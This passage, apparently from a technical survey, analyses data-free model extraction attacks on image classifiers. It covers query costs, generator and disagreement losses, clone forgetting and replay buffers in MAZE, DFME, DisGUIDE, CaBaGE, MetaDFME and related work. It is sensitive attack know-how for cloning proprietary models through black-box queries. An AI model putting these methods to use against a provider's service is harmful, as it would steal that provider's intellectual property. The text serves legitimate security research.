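They also tested how inaccurate the gradient estimate can be. With m = 1, the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient, but it always points slightly in the direction that increases disagreement. When they randomly reversed the estimate half of the time, the clone never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The generator can evidently learn from very inaccurate estimates, provided that they point slightly in the right direction.

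The two groups disagreed about how many directions an attack needs. Kariyappa and colleagues used ten, and Truong and colleagues note that MAZE reportedly failed to learn on CIFAR-10 with very few. With DFME, they needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one or three directions, 16.3 million with five, 13.8 million with eight and 20 million with ten. The query count does not rise steadily, so chance probably accounts for some of the differences, but there is no reason in these results to use ten directions. The choice of loss might explain the disagreement, since a rough estimate is more likely to miss a gradient that is already shrinking.

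### What one round costs

A generator step on a batch of B images takes B × (m + 1) queries: one for each image and one for each of its m altered copies. A clone step takes B queries. If each round has N_G generator steps and N_C clone steps, then

queries per round = B × [N_G × (m + 1) + N_C].

Both papers use one generator step and five clone steps per round. The batch size is 128 in MAZE and 256 in DFME.

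| Attack | Queries for the generator | Queries for the clone | Total per round | Share that trains the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE, m = 10 | 1,408 | 640 | 2,048 | 31% |
| DFME, m = 1 | 512 | 1,280 | 1,792 | 71% |
| DFME, m = 10 | 2,816 | 1,280 | 4,096 | 31% |

Kariyappa and colleagues allowed 30 million queries for CIFAR-10. At these settings, about 20.6 million of them go into gradient estimates.

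MAZE uses each answer to those 20.6 million generator-phase queries in one update and then discards it. It stores images and answers only during the clone phase, and its replay phase draws only on that store. DFME stores no images or answers, so it uses every answer once.

Most of the discarded answers would add little to the clone's training. Ten of every eleven are for altered copies at a distance of 0.001 from the original image, so the victim answers them almost identically. The eleventh is a soft label for an ordinary generated image. Storing the ordinary images with their labels as well would give MAZE 768 pairs per round instead of 640, a fifth more, with no extra queries. The small differences between the other ten answers show how the victim's output changes around the image, but to use them the attacker would need a clone loss that compares slopes as well as answers.

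Even a few real images can reduce the bill considerably. Kariyappa and colleagues also describe MAZE-PD, a version for an attacker who has about 100 of the victim's training images. They add a third network, the critic, which learns to give real images higher scores than generated ones. The generator loss becomes

−KL(victim(x) ‖ clone(x)) − λ · critic(x),

with λ = 10, so training favours images that resemble the real ones as well as images that separate the clone from the victim. The critic needs no answers from the victim, so its training costs no queries. Depending on the data set and the accuracy required, MAZE-PD needed between a half and a twenty-fourth of MAZE's queries.

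### Hard labels and DFMS

Forward differences fail when the victim returns only a hard label. A step of 0.001 almost never changes that label, so the estimate reflects only the change in the clone's output.

Wang's 2021 attack, ZSDB3, gets around this by measuring how far an image lies from the victim's decision boundaries. The measurement takes many queries. *IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) puts it at about 1,000 queries per image for handwritten digits. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu) gives a total of 4 billion queries for the attack.

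Their own attack, DFMS, leaves the victim out of the generator phase. It uses a GAN with a set of proxy images, which can be photographs of unrelated subjects or computer-drawn shapes that overlap on a plain background. A discriminator network estimates the probability D(x) that an image comes from this set, and the first part of the generator loss is

log(1 − D(G(z))).

This falls as the discriminator becomes more likely to mistake the generated image for a proxy image. Minimizing it gives the generated images some general properties of pictures, even if their subjects are wrong.

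The second part is a class-diversity loss. If αⱼ is the clone's average probability for class j over a batch, the loss is

Σⱼ αⱼ ln αⱼ.

With ten classes, this loss is 0 when the clone assigns every image to the same class with certainty, and it reaches its minimum of −2.30 when the average probabilities are equal. A balanced set matters more with hard labels, because the clone learns little about a class that the victim rarely returns. Ideally the attacker would balance the victim's predictions, but the gradient has to pass through a network that the attacker controls, so DFMS balances the clone's predictions instead.

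The full attack has five steps:

1. Train the GAN on the proxy images.
2. Train a first clone on the victim's answers to 50,000 generated and proxy images.
3. Train the generator further with both losses, using this clone to measure diversity.
4. Train a new clone from scratch on the victim's answers to another 50,000 images, all from the improved generator.
5. Alternate one generator step with one clone step until the query budget runs out.

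The preparation takes 100,000 queries, a little over 1% of the 8 million that Sanyal and colleagues then allow for step 5 on CIFAR-10. Each query labels an image for a clone, and none is used to estimate gradients. However, DFMS no longer searches for images on which the clone and the victim differ. It generates varied, picture-like images and relies on some of them to reveal the clone's mistakes.

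### Two clones that disagree

Two attacks published in 2023 return to searching for disagreement, but without querying the victim during the generator phase. Both train a second clone and use it in place of the victim in the generator loss.

*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* justifies the substitution with the triangle inequality. For any image x,

‖clone₁(x) − clone₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖clone₁(x) − victim(x)‖ + ‖clone₂(x) − victim(x)‖.

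The left side is the disagreement between the clones, and the right side is the sum of their errors. Suppose one clone assigns 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", while the other assigns 0.3 and 0.7. The absolute differences add up to 1.2. Whatever the victim outputs, the two errors add up to at least 1.2, so at least one clone is off by 0.6 or more. Images that increase the disagreement raise the minimum total error.

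The attacker owns both clones, so backpropagation gives the exact gradient of their disagreement. This is only a substitute for the gradient that the attacker would get with full access to the victim. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues found that the substitute was closer to the full-access gradient than a single-step forward-difference estimate was. On generated images, this held for both soft and hard labels. The forward-difference estimate is a weak baseline, as the cosine of about 0.02 shows, so the saving in queries is the stronger argument for the method. The generator loss works with either kind of label, so the attacker only has to change the clones' loss to switch between them.

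DisGUIDE, the attack by Rosenthal and colleagues, trains two clones on exactly the same images and answers, so the second clone costs no queries. The clones differ mainly because they start from different random weights. The generator loss has two parts:

L_G = L_D + λ · L_div.

The first is the disagreement loss,

L_D = −(1/(N·K)) Σᵢ Σₖ S(A₁ᵢₖ, A₂ᵢₖ),

where N is the number of images, K is the number of classes, A₁ᵢₖ is the probability that the first clone gives to class k for image i, and S is the standard deviation. For two numbers, the standard deviation is proportional to the difference between them, so this closely resembles the loss in *Dual Student Networks*. The standard deviation also extends easily to three or more clones.

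The second part is the class-diversity loss from DFMS, with the average now taken over both clones:

L_div = Σₖ ωₖ ln ωₖ, where ωₖ = (1/(2N)) Σᵢ (A₁ᵢₖ + A₂ᵢₖ).

If trained on disagreement alone, the generator could keep producing images from the few classes that are hardest for the clones to separate. Rosenthal and colleagues set λ to 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for CIFAR-100. Following a finding by Sanyal and colleagues, they also convert one in eight generated images to greyscale, which seems to improve class balance.

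DisGUIDE is based on the idea that when two clones give different answers, at least one of them must differ from the victim and can learn from the victim's answer.

When both clones make the same mistake, however, they agree, so L_D does not reward the generator for producing more images of that kind. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the clones could in theory come to agree completely on wrong answers. They did not see this happen, but they suggest training again if it does. The clones could still share a smaller number of mistakes, especially since they train on the same data.

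The reasoning is also weaker for hard labels. Suppose one clone assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9, the other assigns it 0.6, and the victim returns the label "cat". L_D counts this as disagreement, but both clones already predict the right class, so training on the label only makes them more confident.

DisGUIDE alternates one generator batch with one batch of 256 queries. With 20 million queries, it runs about 78,000 rounds, compared with about 11,000 for DFME and 9,800 for MAZE at the settings in the table. All three attacks update the generator once per round, so DisGUIDE's generator gets seven to eight times as many updates for the same number of queries.

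### Images the clone is confident about

IDEAL also trains its generator on the clone's predictions, but it produces images that the clone classifies confidently. In each epoch, Zhang and colleagues start with a new, untrained generator. They pair each noise vector z with a randomly chosen class y and train the generator to minimise

CE(clone(G(z)), y) + λ · L_info.

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the clone gives class y a high probability. L_info is the class-diversity loss divided by the number of classes. The clone stays fixed during this stage. The attacker then sends each generated image to the victim once and trains the clone on the hard labels.

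Labels for images that the clone already classifies with confidence are useful early in the attack, because the clone is often wrong about them and the victim's label then corrects a large error. Later, more of the labels will match the clone's predictions, and the clone will learn much less from those. This would make IDEAL better suited to small query budgets, which Zhang and colleagues designed it for.

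The IDEAL paper claims that earlier attacks such as ZSDB3 and DFME may need more than 100 queries per image. This is true of ZSDB3, but DFME at its published settings makes seven queries for every six images it generates. IDEAL's query count is also disputed.

A clone early in its training guides the generator poorly. *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2026) criticises IDEAL and a similar attack, DFHL-RS, for relying on such a clone. The generated images can fit the immature clone's peculiarities, and the generator may suffer mode collapse, where it produces only a few kinds of image. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of generator steps in each epoch because of the first problem.

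The same objection applies to DisGUIDE. Two untrained clones disagree because of their random weights, so their disagreement does not yet reflect anything about the victim. DisGUIDE works without the teacher's gradient from the first step, which shows that earlier distillation work, cited by Truong and colleagues, was too strong in calling that gradient indispensable at the beginning of training. But Rosenthal and colleagues gave DisGUIDE at least 8 million queries, enough to make up for a slow start. With a query budget of a few thousand, the first unhelpful batches would take up much of the total. Truong and colleagues suggest training a rough clone on public images first and then using the generator to find the remaining differences, which would help here too if the attacker can get such images.

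*QUDA* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also presents a data-free attack for small query budgets. Wang and Luan say it combines deep reinforcement learning with weak generative priors. A generative prior is general knowledge about what images look like, which can shorten the cold start. Reinforcement learning suits a black-box victim because it needs only a score for each attempt, not a gradient through the model that produces the score.

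### Several generators and a filter

*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends DisGUIDE with a modified replay buffer and two changes to how the attacker produces queries. The first is an ensemble of eight generators that share each batch of 250 images, so each produces about 31. Each generator trains on the disagreement its own images cause between the two clones. The class-diversity loss applies to the whole batch, so if one generator produces too many birds, the others can lower the loss by producing fewer.

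Each image still passes through only one generator, so the ensemble adds almost no computing time. In a test with CIFAR-10, an attack with four generators ran about as fast as an attack with one. The clones benefit because they no longer depend on a single source of images. If one generator collapses to a few kinds of image, seven-eighths of the batch still comes from the others.

The second change is Selective Query, which filters the images before the attacker pays for any answers:

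1. The generators produce 1,000 candidate images.
2. The two clones classify all of them. Each candidate gets a predicted class, based on the average of the clones' probabilities, and a score for how strongly the clones disagree.
3. The attacker picks the same number of images from each predicted class, starting with the highest scores, until the batch has 250 images.

With ten classes, a selection of 250 images has 25 places per class. If the clones classify only five candidates as trucks, 20 places are left over. The attacker fills half of these with the remaining candidates that have the highest disagreement, whatever their class, and the other half at random. The attacker sends only the 250 chosen images to the victim.

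Like the active-learning loop for public images, this method uses both uncertainty and diversity to select queries, but the attacker can produce a new pool for every batch. It has the same weakness, because the selection depends on the clones' predictions, and the victim may put many of the supposed trucks in another class.

Rosenthal and colleagues added their components to DisGUIDE one at a time, starting with the new replay buffer, and tested them on 13 combinations of data set and victim model. Adding the generator ensemble to the buffer raised the average accuracy in 10 of the 13 cases. Then adding Selective Query raised it in 7 and lowered it in 6. They conclude that all three components help, noting that the number of statistically significant improvements over DisGUIDE rose from 8 to 10 with Selective Query. The evidence for the ensemble is considerably stronger than the evidence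 for Selective Query. Filtering may add little when the generators already produce balanced images on which the clones disagree.

CaBaGE also drops the assumption that the attacker knows how many classes there are. When the victim returns a label that has not appeared before, the attacker adds an output for it to both clones. The weight of the diversity loss changes with the number of classes found so far, K, according to

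λ = 4 / (10 + K).

This gives 0.2 for ten classes and 0.036 for 100, close to the values that DisGUIDE used. Rosenthal and colleagues present their attack as the first that works without knowing the number of classes, but *Dual Student Networks* had made the same claim a year earlier.

### Attacks from late 2025 and 2026

DiMEx, a recent attack by Thesia and Suthar, replaces the untrained generator with a pretrained diffusion model. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) removes the generator altogether to avoid the extra work of training one. It is presented as a distillation method, but it treats the teacher as a black box and uses only its output logits. As its full title indicates, it returns to zeroth-order optimisation, so the attacker must again spend queries on estimating gradients. Saving the generator's training time could therefore be a poor trade where queries are expensive.

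*FlowGuard* (2026), a defence for systems that detect intrusions into energy networks, still takes the older attacks MAZE and DisGUIDE as its examples of data-free attacks, although their developers tested them on small photographs. In 2024, Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in the CaBaGE paper that it was still unclear how well such attacks work on anything other than images.

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) keeps the generator but trains it with meta-learning, a family of methods that prepare a model to adapt to new conditions in a few steps. Its attack, MetaDFME, aims to reduce how much the generated images shift over time, because training on shifting images makes the clone unstable.

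## Why the clone forgets what it has learned

Every data-free attack that keeps training its generator changes the kind of images that the clone learns from. This follows from how the attack finds useful queries, in a cycle of four steps:

1. The disagreement loss steers the generator towards certain images, say those near the victim's boundary between cats and dogs.
2. The victim labels the images, and the clone trains on the labels until it roughly matches the victim there.
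3. These images no longer lower the generator's loss much, so further training moves the generator elsewhere, perhaps to the boundary between ships and trucks.
4. The clone trains on the new images. It uses the same weights for all its answers, so the update also changes its answers near the boundary between cats and dogs, and nothing in the new batch corrects them.

A short calculation shows when step 4 does damage. Let L_old be the clone's loss on earlier images and L_new its loss on the current batch. One small training step on the new batch, with learning rate η, changes the old loss by about

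change in L_old ≈ −η · (∇L_old · ∇L_new).

Training on a new batch lowers the clone's loss on the old images when the gradients of the old and new losses point in similar directions, and raises it when they point in opposing directions. Suppose a clone has two weights, with ∇L_old = (1, −2), ∇L_new = (1, 1) and a learning rate of η = 0.1. One gradient step on the new batch lowers the new loss by about 0.2, but it raises the old loss by about 0.1 because the dot product of the two gradients is −1.

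Replay adds ∇L_old to the step. The old loss then falls by 0.4, and the new loss falls by only 0.1. Replay protects earlier learning in this example, but it halves the progress on the new batch.

### A demonstration in two dimensions

Binici, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data*, described this problem for data-free distillation, in which the teacher corresponds to the victim and the student to the clone. At epoch t, the best images for the generator are

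x*ₜ = the x that maximises D(teacher(x), studentₜ(x)),

where D measures the distance between the two outputs. Training the student on x*ₜ makes that distance small, so at epoch t + 1 the maximum lies somewhere else. Binici and colleagues conclude that the two sets of images have nothing in common. This is exact only if training removes the disagreement completely. An attack that takes one training step per batch leaves some of it, so its images will drift more gradually.

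In a small demonstration of this forgetting, a teacher model learned to sort points on a plane into three classes, red, green and blue. A student model then trained only on synthetic points, with a new set in each epoch. Plots of both models' decision boundaries over three epochs show that, after training on the third set, the student had lost what it had learned about the green class. The demonstration shows that changing the inputs can erase a whole class, but it can't show how often this happens in large networks.

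Their experiments on images suggest a milder problem. Storing earlier images and mixing them into each batch raised accuracy from 91.3% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10, from 92.3% to 92.9% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 98.2% to 98.3% on handwritten digits, but lowered it from 95.4% to 95.0% on house numbers. If students regularly lost whole classes for good, this replay should have helped far more. However, the 92.4% on CIFAR-10 appears to be the highest accuracy at any epoch, since a later paper from the same group lists it as the method's peak. It is therefore weak evidence about how much the student forgot before or after that epoch.

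The clone's forgetting may be temporary, because the attack can partly repair it. When the clone forgets the boundary between cats and dogs, it again differs from the victim there, and a generator trained on that difference is rewarded for producing samples near the boundary again. The attacker then spends more queries on a region they have already explored. DisGUIDE trains its generator on disagreement between two clones, so this repair fails if both clones forget in the same way and still agree with each other.

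"Distribution shift" also has another meaning in this field. *MISLEADER* (2025), which presents a defence against extraction, uses it for the gap between the attacker's synthetic images and the images that ordinary users submit. Its bound on the clone's error uses the Wasserstein distance between the two, which is roughly how far, on average, the synthetic images would have to move to match the real ones. This gap can be large even if the generator never changes. Replay addresses only the shift over time, so a clone that remembers every answer may still do badly on real photographs.

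### How extraction differs from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of models that learn from a sequence of tasks or data sets without losing what they learned before. Researchers in that field have studied forgetting for much longer than extraction researchers have, and their problem resembles extraction because the data change over time and the learner cannot train on everything it has seen at every step. For an attacker, though, the limit is mostly training time, since storage is cheap.

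There are also four differences that affect which remedies work:

- **There are no task boundaries.** Many continual-learning methods save samples or a copy of the model when a task ends. In extraction, the images shift with every generator update, so the attacker has to choose when to save.
- **One fixed function supplies all the labels.** Unless a defence alters its answers, the victim gives the same answer to the same image at the start and at the end of the attack. Old and new answers never contradict each other, so a large enough clone could satisfy all of them.
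- **The stream reacts to the learner.** A continual learner usually gets its tasks in an order that its mistakes do not affect. In extraction, the clone's mistakes determine the next images.
- **Labels cost money.** A continual learner that discards an example loses something it may have got for free. An attacker who discards an answer and needs it again must buy it twice.

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes replay as perhaps the most widely used remedy in continual learning. It explains that a small amount can be enough because learning something usually takes more training than retaining it. A language-model experiment in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) is consistent with this. A model that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions lost an extra 13.1 points during later training. When the model's own earlier training texts made up 6.25% of each batch,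 the extra loss fell to 1.1 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The test covered only a gentle form of later training, so a faster shift might need more replay.

Forgetting seems to depend on how much the new training changes the model's outputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching new tasks to language models and robot controllers, and found that forgetting depended on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model before and after training, measured on the new task. If this carries over to classifiers, choosing training data by disagreement loss is particularly risky, because it selects the images on which the clone's answers have to change most.

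The training objective does not itself preserve old knowledge. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that mixes an old and a new component. If all the training data come from the new distribution, the usual objective drives the weight of the old component to zero, even though the model could represent both. Replay prevents this only if the old samples enter the training data. The proof does not apply directly to a clone, because a clone classifies images and does not have to reproduce their distribution. A clone can fit new images and still classify old ones correctly, but its loss on the newest batch does not ensure this.

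Other work suggests that not every loss of accuracy comes from shifting data. In a small experiment with a language model, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) eliminated forgetting by replaying text the model had generated. But it also found that forgetting depends on the model's capacity, the amount of data and the learning rates. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) found that the order of tasks affects forgetting even when learners replay all their earlier data, and that starting with tasks that have a stronger signal can help prevent it. An attacker has little control over that order, because the generator's samples depend on the clone's mistakes.

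The content of the replayed data also matters. *InstructReplay* (2026) compares several kinds of replay for language models that are learning new facts. Replaying free-running text lowered scores on earlier abilities by an average of 9.2 points, and replaying instructions with answers from a data set lowered them by 7.5. The best method in all six settings replayed instructions with the original model's own answers. An attacker's buffer already has the right source of answers, since it stores what the victim returned, but its inputs are a weaker choice because they are all generated images.

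This weakness also limits how well an attacker can detect forgetting without making queries. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measures how much a model's loss on replay data has risen above its starting point, and replays more when the loss goes up. An attacker could similarly check the clone on early stored answers. This check only detects forgetting that affects the stored data, so it could miss a clone getting worse on real photographs while still matching the stored answers for the generated images.

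### Unstable accuracy in DisGUIDE

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* provides the most striking evidence of unstable learning in extraction itself. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac ran DisGUIDE with a budget of 10 million queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned hard labels. The clone had 51.43% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker with no real test images would not know which of these clones they had.

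DisGUIDE already replays stored samples, but this did not prevent the swings in this experiment, even with a buffer that could hold a million samples. One possible reason is that, after 7.4 million queries, the buffer could hold at most about one in seven of the images sent.

MetaDFME keeps this buffer and changes how the generator trains. Each round has four steps:

1. Make a copy of the generator. If the original has parameters θ, call the copy's parameters θ̂.
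2. Train the copy for two steps on the same kind of disagreement and class-diversity losses that DisGUIDE uses.
3. Move the original part of the way towards the copy: θ ← θ + ε(θ̂ − θ).
4. Generate images with the copy, query the victim, and train the clones on the new answers and on replayed ones.

The rule in step 3 is the same as θ ← (1 − ε)θ + εθ̂, so the original generator works like a running average of its copies. It should retain the features useful in many rounds, which Nguyen and colleagues call meta-representations. Each copy starts from this slowly changing original and adapts to the clones' current mistakes. Images from successive rounds should then differ less. The extra training uses only the clones, so it requires no queries.

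The table gives the average accuracy in each quarter of the 10-million-query budget, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Quarter | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-10 | MetaDFME, CIFAR-10 | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-100 | MetaDFME, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41.90 ± 3.48% | 54.39 ± 5.50% | 12.94 ± 1.71% | 21.76 ± 3.27% |
| Second | 61.20 ± 2.01% | 76.37 ± 0.46% | 27.39 ± 1.63% | 45.35 ± 0.63% |
| Third | 73.40 ± 0.80% | 81.52 ± 0.25% | 38.21 ± 0.63% | 53.46 ± 0.29% |
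| Fourth | 80.94 ± 0.73% | 82.95 ± 0.35% | 46.47 ± 0.78% | 55.54 ± 0.18% |

MetaDFME learns much faster. On CIFAR-10 it leads by 15 points in the second quarter and by 2 in the fourth, and it reaches 75% accuracy after about 2 million queries. This saves a considerable number of queries for an attacker with a small budget.

The evidence for greater stability is harder to interpret, because the intervals describe the uncertainty of an average, while an attacker who stops gets a single clone. Nguyen and colleagues tested the clone every 200 rounds, which gives about 49 readings per quarter. If they calculated the intervals in the usual way, single readings in the last quarter on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for DisGUIDE and 1.3 for MetaDFME. The intervals also widen when accuracy climbs steadily within a quarter, so part of DisGUIDE's spread in the earlier quarters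 comes from the clone improving. The readings of 51.43% and 74.10% are well below the averages for their quarters, which suggests that they come from unusually low points.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the shift in generated images could explain the oscillation, but they do not test this separately. Their additional experiments vary the number of adaptation steps and the learning rates. With one adaptation step, MetaDFME finished at 81.00% on CIFAR-10, slightly below DisGUIDE's 81.82%. It reached 85.24% with two steps and 83.22% with five. DisGUIDE trains its generator for one step per round, so some of MetaDFME's advantage could come from the additional generator training. Running DisGUIDE with two generator steps would test this.

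The swings may have other causes. The clones trained with an initial learning rate of 0.1, and large steps can make accuracy fluctuate even on fixed data. The experiment also departed from DisGUIDE's original setup. Nguyen and colleagues report that DisGUIDE's developers scaled the victim's data to match the range of the generated images. Nguyen's team skipped this step because an attacker would rarely know the right range.

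An attacker's own records could help separate these explanations. If the clone's accuracy still swings after the attacker freezes the generator and trains only on stored answers, new shifts in the images can't be the cause. If the loss on early stored answers rises just as accuracy on real images falls, forgetting becomes a more likely explanation. In a research setting, neither test needs more queries to the victim.

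### Averaging the generator

Do, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Momentum Adversarial Distillation*, had already used a running average to steady the images in data-free distillation. Their method, MAD, keeps a second generator whose parameters θ̃ follow those of the main generator, θ:

θ̃ₜ = α · θ̃ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · θₜ.

With the paper's setting of α = 0.95, the averaged generator moves 5% of the way towards the main one at each stage, and the influence of any one version halves in about 14 stages. The student trains on images from the main generator, which is meant to expose new disagreements, and on images from the averaged one, which reflect the main generator's recent versions.

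Do and colleagues checked that the averaged generator changes more slowly. They compared the answers of a student from 50 steps earlier with the teacher's answers on current images from each generator. The old student matched the teacher better on images from the averaged generator, so those images were closer to what it had already learned. This is more direct evidence about the shift than MetaDFME's accuracy curves.

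They also compared MAD with training on new images only, and with the memory bank that Binici and colleagues had proposed in 2021:

| Data set | New images only | Memory bank | Averaged generator (MAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.38% | 92.09% | 92.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.59% | 61.25% | 64.05% |
| TinyImageNet | 59.75% | 58.66% | 62.32% |
| ImageNet | 41.23% | 43.30% | 45.48% |
| Places365 | 41.84% | 42.38% | 43.67% |
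| Food101 | 60.37% | 61.25% | 61.74% |

Stored images lowered accuracy on the three datasets with small images and raised it on the three with large ones. Do and colleagues suggest that stored samples can become outdated when the student changes suddenly. When they reduced the student's learning rate, its loss on stored images jumped, and it did not recover if the new rate was too low. The stored images still had correct labels, because the teacher never changes, but they may have become less useful for training. The memory bank also trailed MAD before the learning rate changed.

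MAD is much less attractive when the attacker has to pay for answers. The student needs the teacher's answer for every image from both generators, so adding the averaged generator doubles the number of answers per training step. On CIFAR-100, the published settings amount to 15,000 stages of 60 student steps each. If each step uses 256 images from each generator, the student needs about 461 million answers, half of them for images from the averaged generator. The comparison with training on new images only also gives MAD an advantage, because its student sees twice as many freshly generated images.

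An attacker with a small query budget could adapt the idea by querying a few images from the averaged generator and storing the answers. A saved copy of the clone could label these images without any queries, but this would preserve the clone's old mistakes along with its old knowledge. Dropping the main generator would also save queries, but when Do and colleagues trained the student only on the averaged generator's images, it learned for a while and then stopped. MetaDFME avoids the extra queries by averaging the generator's starting point and querying only one set of images per round.

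### Regenerating old images

Another approach is to train a model to recreate earlier images instead of storing them. *Robust and Resource-Efficient Data-Free Knowledge Distillation by Generative Pseudo Replay* (Binici, Aggarwal et al., 2022) does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. After training, the VAE can turn random numbers into images similar to those it was trained on. The student trains on these images together with new ones from the main generator. The VAE also trains on some of its own output, because it could otherwise forget earlier images too.

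A student trained on CIFAR-10 with DFAD, a distillation method without replay, reached its peak accuracy at the 8th of 100 epochs and then declined. Accuracy averaged over all epochs of several runs gives a more general measure of the problem. On CIFAR-100, this average was 54.9% for DFAD, 64.4% for the memory bank and 70.2% with the VAE. On CIFAR-10, the memory bank did worse than DFAD (83.3% against 86.1%), while the VAE method reached 87.4%. These methods also train their generators differently, so the numbers do not isolate the effect of replay. A test on handwritten digits isolated it better by adding the VAE to DFAD itself, which prevented the decline.

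An ordinary VAE did not work well. The teacher's average confidence was 72% on new generated images but only 14% on the VAE's reconstructions. When Binici and colleagues added random noise to real and synthetic images, the teacher's label changed more often for the synthetic ones. Two generated images can look almost the same and still get different labels, so an attacker can't safely reuse a stored answer for a reconstruction of the original image and has to query the victim again.

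The remedy in the 2022 paper makes extraction harder still, because both of its steps use information from inside the teacher. It trains the VAE to reproduce the responses of the teacher's last layers, and it adjusts the VAE's inputs so that the teacher assigns the images evenly to the classes. An attacker would have to use the clone instead, and the clone may be wrong about the images it has forgotten.

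In return, the VAE takes up 2.1 megabytes, compared with 20 megabytes for the memory bank on CIFAR-10. It could help engineers who have many large images or worry that stored images reveal private training data. For an attacker, the extra 18 megabytes is negligible, while every regenerated image needs a new query. Storing the original images with their answers is therefore better when queries are the main expense.

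### Learning from several black-box models

Extraction can also be used for continual learning when the learner has no access to the data for its tasks. A hospital, for example, might offer a diagnostic model through a paid interface but keep its patients' records private. *Continual Learning From a Stream of APIs* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for extracting such models one after another into a single clone. The clone can forget everything it learned from an earlier victim, as well as earlier images from the current one.

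For each new victim, two generators produce images on which the clone's outputs differ from the victim's. A further loss makes the two generators produce different images from the same random input, and another balances the classes. Training the generators with forward differences, as in DFME, requires extra queries. After each task, the method stores a small number of images with the victim's outputs and replays them during later tasks. Replaying them requires no further queries and remains possible even if the earlier provider closes its service.

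Yang and colleagues add a second safeguard. They save a frozen copy of the clone after each task and run the same images through both it and the current clone. At each layer, they measure the distance between the internal features of every pair of images, and train the current clone to keep its pattern of distances similar to the frozen copy's. This limits how much the clone changes without fixing any individual weight.

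Backward transfer measures forgetting as the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after the model has learned later ones. On house numbers split into several tasks, a model trained on the real data in sequence, without any protection against forgetting, reached 62.62% average accuracy, with a backward transfer of −43.21 points. The clone used no real data and reached 94.29%, with a backward transfer of −2.50 points. A standard continual learner with all the real data reached 95.84%.

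Without real data, the method was almost completely successful only on digits. Harder images required a small share of real data, and with it the method achieved 0.97 times the accuracy of standard continual learning on CIFAR-10, 0.75 times on CIFAR-100 and 0.69 times on MiniImageNet.

This learner knows when each task ends and can save its frozen copy then. An attacker with a single victim has no such signal, but could save a copy at regular intervals instead. Comparing the current clone with the saved copy would need no queries, but a copy saved during one of the dips seen in DisGUIDE would keep the clone close to a bad state.

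## How a replay buffer reuses queried samples

With a replay buffer, the attacker can train the clone on old answers while still paying for new ones. Each round of the attack updates the generator and then runs four steps:

1. The generator produces a batch of images, and the attacker queries the victim with them.
2. The clone trains on the images and the victim's answers.
3. The attacker adds the images and answers to the buffer.
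4. The attacker draws b batches at random from the buffer and trains the clone on each of them.

The number b is the replay frequency. Only step 1 requires queries. With b = 3 and 256 images per batch, the clone trains on 1,024 examples per round, but only 256 of them require new queries. Step 4 uses the same loss as step 2, but with a stored answer instead of a new one.

### From MAZE to DisGUIDE

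MAZE already had a replay phase in 2020, although the CaBaGE paper credits DisGUIDE with introducing replay to data-free extraction. Rosenthal and colleagues say that DisGUIDE follows MAZE's algorithm. In each round of MAZE, the clone trains on five new batches of 128 images and then on ten stored batches, so b = 2. The store starts empty, and Kariyappa and colleagues never remove anything from it. After 30 million queries, it contains about 9.4 million images with their answers. The images alone take up roughly 29 gigabytes uncompressed.

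DisGUIDE stores queried samples in a fixed-size circular buffer. Once the buffer is full, each new sample overwrites the oldest one. Both clones train on the same replayed batches. The default size is one million samples, about 3 gigabytes, so at the end of an attack with 8 million queries the buffer contains only the last eighth of the images, whereas MAZE can replay images from any point in the attack.

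| Attack | What the buffer keeps | New batches per round | Stored batches per round | b | Replayed share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Every answer from the clone phase | 5 | 10 | 2 | 67% |
| DisGUIDE | The latest million | 1 | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| CaBaGE | Up to a million, divided by class | 1 | 12 | 12 | 92% |

In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, MetaDFME keeps DisGUIDE's buffer and gives every stored sample an equal chance of selection.

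These frequencies are high by the standards of continual learning. *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?* (2023) replays one stored example for every 100 new ones. This corresponds to b = 0.01, so DisGUIDE replays 300 times as much and CaBaGE 1,200 times as much. An attacker replays samples both to prevent forgetting and to learn more from each answer.

### How many times the clone sees each answer

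The papers on these attacks do not report how often the clone trains on a given answer, but a short calculation from the published settings gives an estimate. Suppose a full buffer has s places, each batch has B images, and every stored sample has the same chance of selection. Each round adds B new samples and removes the B oldest, so a sample stays for s/B rounds. In each round, the attacker draws b × B samples from the s in the buffer, so a given sample comes up bB/s times on average. Over its whole stay,

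expected replays = (s/B) × (bB/s) = b.

The buffer size does not affect how many times a sample is replayed on average. In an attack with 8 million queries, batches of 256, a buffer of one million and b = 3, a sample stays in the buffer for about 3,900 rounds. In each round it has a chance of about 0.08% of being in one of the three replayed batches, so it is replayed three times on average. In a buffer of 50,000, the sample stays for only 195 rounds, but its chance per round is 20 times as high, so the average is still three.

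Because the draws are random, some samples are replayed more often than others. The number of replays per sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean b, so the probability that a sample leaves the buffer without being replayed is about e^(−b). This is about 5% at b = 3 and about six in a million at b = 12.

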